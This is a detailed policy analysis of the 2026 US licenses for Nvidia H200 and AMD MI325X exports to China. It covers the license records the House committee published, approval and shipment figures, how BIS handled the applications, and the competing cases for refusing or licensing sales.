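ECRA normally keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders could not easily see how BIS was applying the January policy. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of the applications for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. ECRA allows this if the committee finds that withholding the information is contrary to the national interest. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

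Far fewer chips were shipped than approved. Nvidia's revenue suggests that it had sold roughly 90,000 to 130,000 H200s to Chinese customers by late October, and some of those may never have reached the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

### The license records

According to a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, companies had requested 3,444,160 chips since December, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them (about 26%) on 21 applications (J News Network, *House panel releases records*, 2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

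The table lists the buyers for which press accounts give quantities. Most of the figures come from Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026) and HK01's *黃仁勳辭職｜中國企業申請進口344萬枚先進晶片 港科大申1.2萬枚*. The figures for DiDi, a ride-hailing company, come from Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

| Buyer, with subsidiaries | Chips requested | Chips approved by May 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
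| Alibaba | 948,950 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 658,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi | at least 99,780 | 99,780 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | 12,240 | none (pending) |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All others | up to 1,528,190 | 358,088 |
| Total | 3,444,160 | 879,868 |

DiDi got permission for more chips than Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud providers. The committee's list of highlights left out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which got permission for as many chips as Tencent. About 41% of the approved chips were for buyers that the press mostly ignored. The applicants also included Tesla's Shanghai operations, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

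BIS approved sales of exactly 75,000 chips in at least six cases. Nvidia could sell that many to each of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD could sell that many to each of ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi. This looks like a ceiling on what one buyer could get from one chipmaker. The January regulation contains no such ceiling, so BIS probably applied it case by case or told applicants what it would accept. Nvidia described the licenses as having "strict conditions and limited volumes", which fits either explanation.

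The requested quantities are less reliable than they appear. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, a Bloomberg report by Eastland and Ford, says that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. But J News Network, a local site that uses automated reporting, reports that Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025, to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. The summary lists only 150,000 chips for Tencent from both chipmakers combined. If the site read the document correctly, Nvidia may have replaced its first application with a smaller one that BIS was willing to grant. If so, Tencent's perfect approval rate means little, and 3.4 million may understate how many chips Chinese companies first wanted.

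A remark by Mast gives this reading some support. In January, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he complained of requests to sell "millions" of chips to companies like Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba's 948,950 and the larger Tencent figure add up to about 1.4 million, and with the smaller Tencent figure the total is 1.1 million.

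BIS did not necessarily refuse the 2.56 million chips that it had not approved. The university's application of April 6 was still pending. ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary requested 508,000 Nvidia chips, and HK01 reports that BIS "returned without action" that application, meaning it made no decision. This was expected under the January rule, which excluded Chinese-owned companies abroad from case-by-case review. Excluding the Malaysian request raises the approval rate from 26% to 30%. According to Caixin, the total also includes re-exports and transfers within China, both of which the rule had left under the presumption of denial. It is unclear whether BIS refused the other 874,000 chips meant for Alibaba, returned those applications or was still considering them.

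Much of the reaction in Washington concerned the Pentagon's list of Chinese Military Companies. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,868 chips approved as of November, or 31%. Only Tencent, with 17%, was on the list when BIS granted the approvals. Eastland and Ford report that the Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by Outlook India, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips went to companies on the list. That share is right for approvals if all four companies are counted, but it does not measure deliveries.

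### Beijing's decisions and the first deliveries

A licensed H200 still has to pass an American laboratory test and get through Chinese customs. In mid-January, just as the American rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told import agents the H200 could not enter the country. Officials also called in technology companies and told them to buy the chip only when necessary. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, mostly for three large internet companies.

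That approval did not lead to quick deliveries. Nvidia had its first H200 license by February. In May, about ten Chinese companies had US clearance to buy the chip but none had received any, according to a Reuters count cited by Outlook India. The committee's records also list the approved applications as "approved, not shipped". That status dates from May 11, but some news reports in November repeated it as if it were current.

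Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14 that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

In August, Beijing cleared deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent through its own case-by-case import licenses. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes these as the first deliveries and reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. James puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips apiece, while the committee's records show 75,000 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. James's figure may be a loose estimate, or BIS may have approved more after May.

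The condition matters because the two governments treat Hong Kong differently. American export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so an H200 that lands there counts as an export to China. But China's customs service does not consider that chip to have entered the mainland yet. A company could therefore receive all the chips its American license allows while most of them sat in Hong Kong, and Nvidia could record a sale even if none of the chips reached a mainland data center.

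Nvidia's largest known H200 sales to China came in the quarter that ended on October 25. It booked $2.4 billion from them, about 2.2% of its data center revenue, according to Eastland and Ford. The share was below 1% in the previous quarter.

On November 17, Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after the company ousted Jensen Huang, told investors that it had halted all H200 shipments to China, including those the US had approved. Nvidia had made only a fraction of the shipments its licenses allowed, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). Two days later, after the committee published the license records, the company repeated that it had stopped shipping, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, a Reuters report.

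The halt was Nvidia's decision, and Nvidia could resume shipping without applying again if its H200 licenses are still valid. BIS said in 2023 that its licenses generally run for four years and that exporters leave many of them partly unused, according to Al Arabiya's *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023). The H200 licenses may run as long, unless BIS revokes them. The halt does not apply to AMD, which had approval for at least 225,000 chips. AMD said only that it complies with export law, and the number of MI325Xs it has shipped to China is not publicly known.

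### Whether the figures fit together

Nvidia reports revenue and BIS counts chips, so comparing their figures requires a price per chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was quoting Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200, depending on order size. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 chips. It would buy 120,000 at $20,000 each and about 69,000 at $35,000.

We can only estimate an upper bound for the previous quarter. If data center revenue was no higher than the October quarter's roughly $109 billion, a share below 1% means less than $1.1 billion, or fewer than about 41,000 chips. Kessler would probably not have called 41,000 chips "very few", so the true number was probably well below that, unless most of them moved in the two weeks after he testified. The two quarters would then total at most about 130,000 H200s.

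Sales of 90,000 to 130,000 chips are consistent with most of the record. By May, BIS had approved at least 250,000 Nvidia chips and at most about 655,000. The total is uncertain because some approved buyers' chipmaker is unknown. Sales at that level would be at most about half of what BIS approved, which is also consistent with Beijing admitting some chips and holding back most of the rest.

The reported figure of about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong does not fit the other evidence. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, nearly five times the most that Nvidia can have earned from H200s in China over the two quarters. To have sold them all without exceeding that maximum, Nvidia would have had to charge less than $6,000 each. Kessler's "very few" included Hong Kong, so nearly all of the chips would also have had to arrive after mid-July.

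There are several ways out, none of them confirmed:

- Nvidia or a distributor may have moved the chips to Hong Kong before customers took ownership. Nvidia would then have booked little revenue for them so far.
- The number may include AMD's chips, or chips that came without a license.
- Someone may have confused chips licensed for shipment with chips that had arrived. The number is suspiciously close to the 655,000 that is the most BIS can have approved for Nvidia by May.

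The third seems most likely, but receipts from the 25% import tariff could test it. At a declared value of $27,000 per chip, the duty would be about $4 billion on 600,000 chips and less than $900 million on 130,000.

H200s can also reach China outside this record. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces had bought some in October despite being on a US export blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Since the January rule excludes companies on the Entity List, either the chips came by another route or someone broke the terms of a license. A count of licensed sales would not include chips that came by another route.

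### How BIS handled the applications

The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals, but an Nvidia spokesperson told Eastland and Ford that review and licensing took more than half a year. These accounts could both be true, since an application can wait for months and then be approved quickly. Records showing when each agency gave its view would help settle this, but the published accounts contain only application dates and outcomes.

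Four lawmakers questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, behind closed doors on December 2. According to the committee's summary of his testimony, reported by The Straits Times, Kessler gave Nvidia the government's proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and the companies sent back edits. At Kessler's request, Teter joined a call with US agencies and explained what the Chinese companies wanted.

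Regulators often ask exporters whether a condition is workable, because a condition that no buyer can meet amounts to a refusal. This case is unusual because BIS had skipped public comment on the January rule. If the call concerned that rule, Chinese buyers got to comment on it when the American public did not. If it concerned the terms of individual licenses, the buyers were helping to write the limits on their own use of the chips. It is unclear whether BIS accepted any of their edits, and neither the Commerce Department nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters. The summary comes from a committee whose chairman is sponsoring a bill to restrict these sales, and the full testimony is not public.

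One of Nvidia's license applications, dated April 6, was for 40,800 H200s bound for New Century Lettall Data Service. RedState, a conservative site, draws on an investigation by the New York Times and the research firm Strider Technologies to identify the company as the Hong Kong subsidiary of Century Litong. The sister of Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, holds a significant stake in Century Litong. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over possible chip smuggling, and it denies wrongdoing. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to New Century Lettall and will not do so, but that does not explain why it applied.

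The applications also list installers, the firms that would set up the chips at the buyer's site. Times reporters found the listed offices of two installers, Beijing New Matrix and Maginfra, empty, which is a warning sign under BIS's guidance to exporters. They also traced two of New Matrix's owners to a company that the Commerce Department had blacklisted in 2024, and found that Maginfra shared staff and patents with Inspur, a blacklisted server maker.

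The committee called some of these firms "possible chip-smuggling fronts". According to J News Network, its summary relies on public reports for Maginfra, New Matrix and a third company, Aivres Systems. So the committee adds that these firms appeared on several Nvidia applications, but it gives no evidence of its own that they smuggled anything. It is also unclear how many of those applications BIS approved.

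According to Goel, the Commerce Department replied that its decisions follow the January rule, which "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. BIS also said it had given Congress details of approved and rejected applications. Neither statement explains how BIS checked a particular buyer or installer. BIS could not have learned much from the applicants' own assessments because, according to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low".

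## The case for refusing licenses

BIS has a reason to refuse an application when it doubts the buyer or installer. The broader case for denial would hold even if every buyer were honest and every chip stayed where its license required. Its supporters argue that compute, the calculating capacity a developer or country can use, is a main input to frontier AI, that China can't yet make enough good chips, and that frontier AI brings military and intelligence advantages. If they are right, each chip sold to China would narrow a lead that the United States could otherwise keep.

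### From chips to a national lead

The most detailed version comes from Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), he judged that China equaled or surpassed the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that the United States clearly led only in chips. He also estimated that the compute used for a frontier training run had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a stock of chips just big enough for one frontier run would provide less than a quarter of the compute needed for a frontier run a year later, and about 6% after two years. If the trend lasts, a shortage that hardly matters at first will become severe.

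In Mallaby and McGuire's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire said DeepSeek's strong model of early 2025 had not surprised him, because a developer could still do well with relatively few chips. This argument is hard to refute, since any good Chinese model might only mean that the controls have yet to take full effect. But he also made a prediction that is easier to test, that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute for a frontier training run in any reasonable time.

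Developers also need compute between training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research. Carnegie expects a country's lead to compound as better products bring in money for more research. Chinese engineers might make up for missing chips with better algorithms, but the AI developer Anthropic points out in *2028* (2026) that finding those algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips.

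McGuire projected that even if Huawei made twice as many AI chips in 2025 as the highest public estimate, it would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power that year and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI, a research group, puts Huawei's current output below 4% of Nvidia's and identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. These forecasts rest partly on company roadmaps, but Chinese executives describe the same shortage. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, collected their remarks for Congress. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he reports that the Alibaba scientist Lin Junyang gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years. However, executives who want to buy American chips have a reason to stress their need for them.

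Pottinger expects H200s to help China with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare, surveillance, drones and electronic warfare, among other things. Anthropic gives the example of its Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. On this account, a civilian company's chips could benefit China's military even if the military never used them.

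The conclusion also requires that American chips add to China's supply instead of replacing Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that they would, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. It estimated that with no sales and no smuggling, the United States would get at least 21 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China would, and that unlimited H200 sales would cut the ratio to less than seven.

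Sales could also shrink the US lead by leaving American buyers with fewer advanced chips, if H200s made for China displace Blackwell chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, addressed this concern in his GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. The January rule's supply certifications address the same problem, but not the compute that China gains.

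### Who argues for denial

National security adviser Jake Sullivan announced the Biden administration's change of aim three weeks before the October 2022 rule. He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For some technologies, including advanced chips, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase that both JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* and CSIS's *Seismic Shift* quote from his speech. Trump's offer of H200s but not Blackwell or Rubin chips is close to the earlier sliding scale.

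McGuire recalls that officials disagreed about how reliably more compute would keep producing better AI. They nevertheless expected the controls to be worthwhile either way, because the United States would gain a great deal if chips proved decisive and lose little if they did not. Critics dispute that the losses would be small, pointing to lost revenue, a protected market for Huawei and a lost chance to cooperate with Beijing.

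Jon Finer, Sullivan's deputy, says in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* (2026) that the Biden administration refused to trade chip controls for concessions on other matters. He takes Beijing's growing complaints as a sign that the controls worked, though the complaints show only that the controls hurt China. In September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A White House spokesman replied that Biden had "freely let critical technologies flow overseas". Nvidia did sell A800s, H800s and H20s to China under Biden.

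Representative Gregory Meeks of New York and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, both Democrats, have made a statutory argument that doesn't depend on who is ahead in AI. In a letter summarized in *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025), they cited ECRA's policy of restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's "military potential". They noted that the Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications".

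Mast's position is less clear. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he describes a race in which a lead grows because AI helps improve AI. But Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* reports that at the same hearing he answered Democratic critics of the January rule by citing its ban on military end users. Three weeks later, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026), he described his aim as "no Chinese military end-users". Keeping chips from the military is a narrower aim than staying ahead of China's civilian developers.

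Among AI developers, Anthropic has argued for denial most openly. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official who now works there, told the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough. Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that the United States can control. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would receive the chips, so it has a commercial interest in denial, just as Nvidia has one in sales. Conservative groups without that interest also argue for denial, including the Heritage Foundation in *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*.

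### Three goals and the policies they support

Supporters of denial often switch between three goals: slowing military use, keeping a lead in frontier AI, and gaining time for safety work or negotiation. These goals lead to different decisions about the same sale, such as the approved sale of nearly 100,000 chips to the ride-hailing company DiDi.

If the aim is to keep chips from China's armed forces, BIS can license the sale to DiDi as long as it can verify who uses the chips. The January rule's end-user conditions fit this aim. Supporters of denial must also argue that civilian use can't be separated from military use. Representative Jim Costa, a California Democrat, said the ban on military use "rings hollow" given China's policy of military-civil fusion, and Pottinger thought it might be impossible to enforce. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization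 Playbook* adds that software for commercial supply chains can also coordinate military logistics. That point alone would justify refusing sales of ordinary servers too, so the case for denial needs evidence that advanced chips make a large military difference.

**Keeping a lead in frontier AI.** DiDi's chips matter for this goal even if their use is innocent, because they add to the compute that Chinese developers might rent or buy. A government pursuing this goal would limit China's total compute from every source, including smuggled chips, rented chips and chips made in China with foreign tools. Whether it would refuse every license depends on how big a lead it wants. Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" rules out any sales. A government that wanted only a comfortable lead could set a cap, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks it matters most whether China gets a few hundred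 thousand H200-class chips or several million.

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it says would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. It fears that in a close race, companies would skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate. This goal supports refusing licenses for a limited period, with a plan for using the time. It could also support granting licenses in exchange for verified safety commitments, which Finer's rule against bargaining excludes.

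Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's host on the podcast, objected that the controls may have ruined the chances of an agreement. In 2022, he suggested, Washington could have asked China to help keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states, but it chose to treat China as the threat. McGuire replied that Beijing sees arms control as a tool Washington used to defeat the Soviet Union. He also argued that rivals can cooperate without sharing technology, and gave the example of the United States and Russia quietly working together on locks that keep a stolen nuclear weapon from being armed. Mallaby had found researchers and executives in China who took AI safety seriously, but his visit and McGuire's recollections can't establish how Beijing would have answered an offer in 2022.

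### Why they don't accept that the H200 is old

Trump's exclusion of Blackwell and Rubin chips does little to reassure supporters of denial, because they compare whole data centers, which can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), it takes roughly 228,000 H200s to match 100,000 B200s. At a rated power of about 700 watts per H200 and 1,000 watts per B200, the H200s would draw 160 megawatts and the B200s 100, not counting cooling. The operator would also have to connect more than twice as many chips, and some would wait longer for results from others.

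The Institute for Progress estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster. China has plenty of electricity, and its government could subsidize part of the difference. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known clusters still used mainly Hopper chips.

The estimate assumes training with 8-bit numbers. Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers, but Hopper chips cannot. If developers learn to train large models that way, the institute's figures imply that matching a Blackwell cluster with H200s would cost about five times as much. The institute also found that a chip generation typically stays in use for frontier training for about four years. On that pattern, the H100, which dates from 2022, would be used for frontier training only until the end of 2026, though the H200 came later.

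Even then, the H200 would be old only in comparison with American chips. It computes about a third faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C and has 50 percent more memory bandwidth, and Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before late 2027.

### If China finds substitutes

Refusing licenses limits China's compute only while substitutes are scarce. If Huawei could fill China's data centers, refusing an H200 license would deprive Nvidia of a sale without reducing China's compute. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that refusals help Chinese chipmakers reach that point sooner by giving them the customers that Nvidia loses.

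David Feith, who served under Trump at the State Department and the National Security Council, rejects this argument. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, so it hardly needs a license refusal to prompt it to build an industry (Feith 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). The think tank CNAS (2025) adds that a chip is a one-off purchase, which gives the seller little lasting hold over the buyer. And if Huawei already sells all it can make, extra customers won't let it make more. This last point is strongest in the short run, since profits from a protected market could later pay for new factories.

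Feith therefore says that controls on chipmaking equipment may matter more than controls on chips. A government that refused H200 licenses but let China buy the equipment would shorten the time its refusals were effective. Even a policy that restricted both would have limits. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts.

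Smuggled and rented chips are substitutes too. Feith cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. McGuire acknowledged that Chinese companies could lawfully train models on American cloud services. BIS's November 2026 controls on data centers abroad cover part of that gap. If a refused buyer can turn to a smuggler or a cloud company, each refusal removes less compute than the chip would have supplied.

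### What a lead is worth

Mallaby doubts that being three to six months ahead matters much. A law firm that wants to use a new model has to get its clients' consent, protect their data and reorganize its work, and the country whose firms make these changes faster may gain more than the one with the better model. McGuire answered that faster adoption couldn't make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He added that the United States would fall behind if China adopted AI faster and had equally good models.

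This is a good reason to want a long lead, but it supports denying licenses only if denial can produce one. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. It thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if Washington also stopped smuggling, Chinese access to data centers abroad, and distillation, which is training a model on a rival model's answers. Refusing H200 licenses would be only one part of that program.

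Some supporters expect even a short lead to grow by itself. Mallaby recalls the head of a major AI company telling him that the controls had to slow China for only three or four years, after which the race would be over. McGuire says the administration never relied on this scenario, and he notes that distillation lets followers benefit from the leader's progress. If he is right, the United States would have to keep renewing its lead, and the controls would have no natural end date.

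The months gained help with safety only if developers use them for safety work. No export rule requires that, and American companies would still be racing one another if China fell far behind. Feith sees no conflict between strict export controls and light regulation at home. That combination suits the goal of staying ahead, but it lets the companies decide whether to slow down.

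## The case for licensed sales

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, accepts that selling chips to China gives Chinese developers more compute. "So what?" he said to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. He thinks China will have plenty of compute whatever Washington does, and that the United States gains more by supplying some of it than by leaving the market to Huawei. But he does not want every sale approved. He told House committees on December 1, 2026 that national security "must set the boundaries" and that America should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

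The case for licensed sales depends heavily on the forecast that China will have enough chips anyway. Huang told Patel that Huawei already ships "millions" of them, and that Chinese operators can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because they have cheap electricity and empty data centers. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. The economist Noah Smith asks in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026) why China would need Nvidia at all if it had all the compute it needed. Huang's best answer is that Nvidia's chips are easier to program. His case therefore works only if Nvidia's chips are better enough for Chinese companies to prefer them, but not so much better that having them decides who leads in AI.

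### What supporters hope to gain

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Quartz. He said the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that they keep buying. He also linked the renewed H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, Newsio (2025) reports. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, backed H200 sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Trump emphasized jobs and money for taxpayers.

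The officials who wrote the rule gave vaguer reasons. Under Secretary Kessler said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American ecosystem. In the preamble to the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" but does not mention Huawei or dependence.

These aims call for different sales policies. A government that wants Chinese developers to rely on American chips should supply them steadily, but one that wants concessions on magnets must be ready to stop selling. Weakening Huawei requires large sales, preferably at low prices, while a government that mainly wants revenue would prefer high prices.

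### How CUDA could keep customers

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers have spent almost two decades building tools and libraries on it, and a team that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite or retune part of its code and check that the models still work. Huang compares CUDA to x86 and ARM, two processor designs that are hard to displace because so much software runs on them. He told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and he wants them to keep writing software for Nvidia's chips.

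Huang is more concerned about sales outside China. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. These models run best on the chips they were developed on, so a company in India or the Middle East that adopts one has a reason to buy the same kind of chips, whether from Nvidia or Huawei. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

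Patel pointed out that switching chips is possible, since Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that it takes a lot of work. Both are right, but the work is easiest for companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, which have many engineers and spread the cost over tens of thousands of chips. Small developers probably find it harder to leave CUDA than the largest buyers do.

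Patel also doubted that Huawei could win customers abroad with a model better suited to its chips if those chips were several manufacturing generations behind. Huang answered that design and software matter more than manufacturing. He said Blackwell is 50 times better than Hopper, although its transistors improved by only about 75%. But this argument also makes Nvidia look less vulnerable, because if design and software matter most, Nvidia should be well placed to make a model written for Huawei run well on its own chips.

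Huang often compares AI chips to 5G, where he thinks the United States let China's equipment makers take the lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has made the same comparison. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* objects that the spread of American chips does not make people dependent on American models, since many users of open Chinese models are Western companies running them on American chips. This counts against Huang's claim that American infrastructure opens markets for American models, but is consistent with his narrower claim that Chinese models developed on Nvidia's chips help Nvidia sell chips.

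### Whether dependence gives Washington power

Supporters sometimes see China's dependence on US chips as a source of leverage as well as loyal customers. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compares Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's, saying it wants to "hook" China, "and then once they're hooked up, we have power over them". Huang told the House committees that setting the global standard could strengthen Washington's ability to decide who gets the most advanced technology.

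A supplier has this power only if it is willing to cut off supply, and the more likely a buyer thinks a cutoff is, the harder it will look for substitutes. Suppose a Chinese company saves $40 million a year by staying with Nvidia, including the cost of rewriting its software, and a sudden cutoff would cost it $200 million. If it thinks the chance of a cutoff is 10% a year, its expected annual loss is $20 million and it stays. At 30%, the expected loss is $60 million and it should start moving to Huawei. Even after a cutoff, the company could keep using the chips it already has.

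Chinese companies had good reason to take the threat seriously, because Washington had stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. Announcing the strategy also seems to have hurt it. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that China intensified its move away from foreign chips after Lutnick's "addicted" remark.

One reply is that Washington could reserve the threat for something extreme, such as a war, and otherwise supply chips reliably. The company in the example might then estimate the yearly risk at 2% and stay. But Chinese buyers would have to believe that later presidents would keep the promise, and that Washington would not use the chips to bargain over magnets in the meantime.

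Huang can also drop the claim that sales give Washington power and argue only that they have commercial benefits. Nvidia would keep its customers, and Chinese developers would keep improving software that runs on its chips, even if Washington never threatened anyone. These benefits are less than Lutnick promised, but arguing only for them avoids the contradiction.

Either version requires Beijing to let Chinese companies buy the chips. Days after Trump's H200 announcement, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips", he thought because it wanted "semiconductor independence", according to Commersant. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales. The Congressional Research Service notes that China already limits foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies become more capable. If Beijing treats H200s the same way, it will admit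 them only until Huawei can meet demand. Amodei, who expects this, wrote in January that China will build its own chip industry "one way or another" and that sales would give it a big boost in the meantime.

### Taking customers from Huawei

Huang argues that if Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei gets a protected home market. Huawei's sales there pay for research, and its manufacturers learn to produce chips with fewer defects as they make more of them. Huawei can then compete abroad with better and cheaper products. Licensed H200 sales would take away some of that revenue and experience.

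Analysts who do not sell chips, including those at ITIF, have made similar arguments. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls on AI chips were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. In his introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson describes the US approach as a risk to long-term US control.

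A licensed sale takes revenue from Huawei only if the buyer would otherwise have bought from Huawei. About 75,000 H200s match roughly 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs in arithmetic speed. If ByteDance buys the H200s and 100,000 Ascend chips go unsold, Huawei loses the revenue and China's total arithmetic capacity hardly changes. If another Chinese company buys those Ascend chips, Huawei loses nothing and China gains all the computing power of the H200s. Supporters of licensed sales therefore can't count the full harm to Huawei from chips that also relieve a Chinese shortage.

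Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, competition from Nvidia could force it to charge less, which would leave it less money for research. This effect might be modest while demand is far above supply.

Smith notes that hardly anyone in the debate wants to sell China the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on such equipment were crucial to America's lead. Withholding the machines while selling the chips is a coherent policy because it limits what Huawei can make and gives its potential customers an alternative. But while Huawei lacks the machines to meet demand, Nvidia's sales would take few customers from it. They could take many if Huawei's factories catch up with demand, though by then Huawei might also have a chip as good as the H200.

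### How far behind the exported chip should be

In July 2025, Lutnick reassured critics that China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, the H20. Five months later, Trump offered the much faster H200. Days earlier, Huang had told reporters that Nvidia couldn't "degrade the chips that we sell to China" because buyers there "won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He wanted to offer the most competitive chips possible.

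If BIS keeps the January rule's fixed ceilings, the gap between the chips American companies use and those that can be licensed for sale to China will grow as American companies move from Blackwell to Rubin and its successors. But Huawei plans to match the H200 from late 2027. If it does, the H200 would no longer be one step ahead of what China can build, and Nvidia would need a higher ceiling to keep its Chinese customers.

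Lutnick's strategy requires a chip that is better than Huawei's best but clearly worse than America's best. If Nvidia is three generations ahead of Huawei, it can sell China a chip that is two generations behind its newest and still better than Huawei's. If its lead shrinks to one generation, the only chip better than Huawei's is Nvidia's newest. The argument for sales is therefore easiest to make while Huawei is weak, which is also when refusing sales deprives China of the most.

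The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also wanted to make China more dependent, but it told Lutnick to tie the ceiling to the best chip China can make in quantity rather than to Nvidia's product range. It also proposed limiting China's total computing power.

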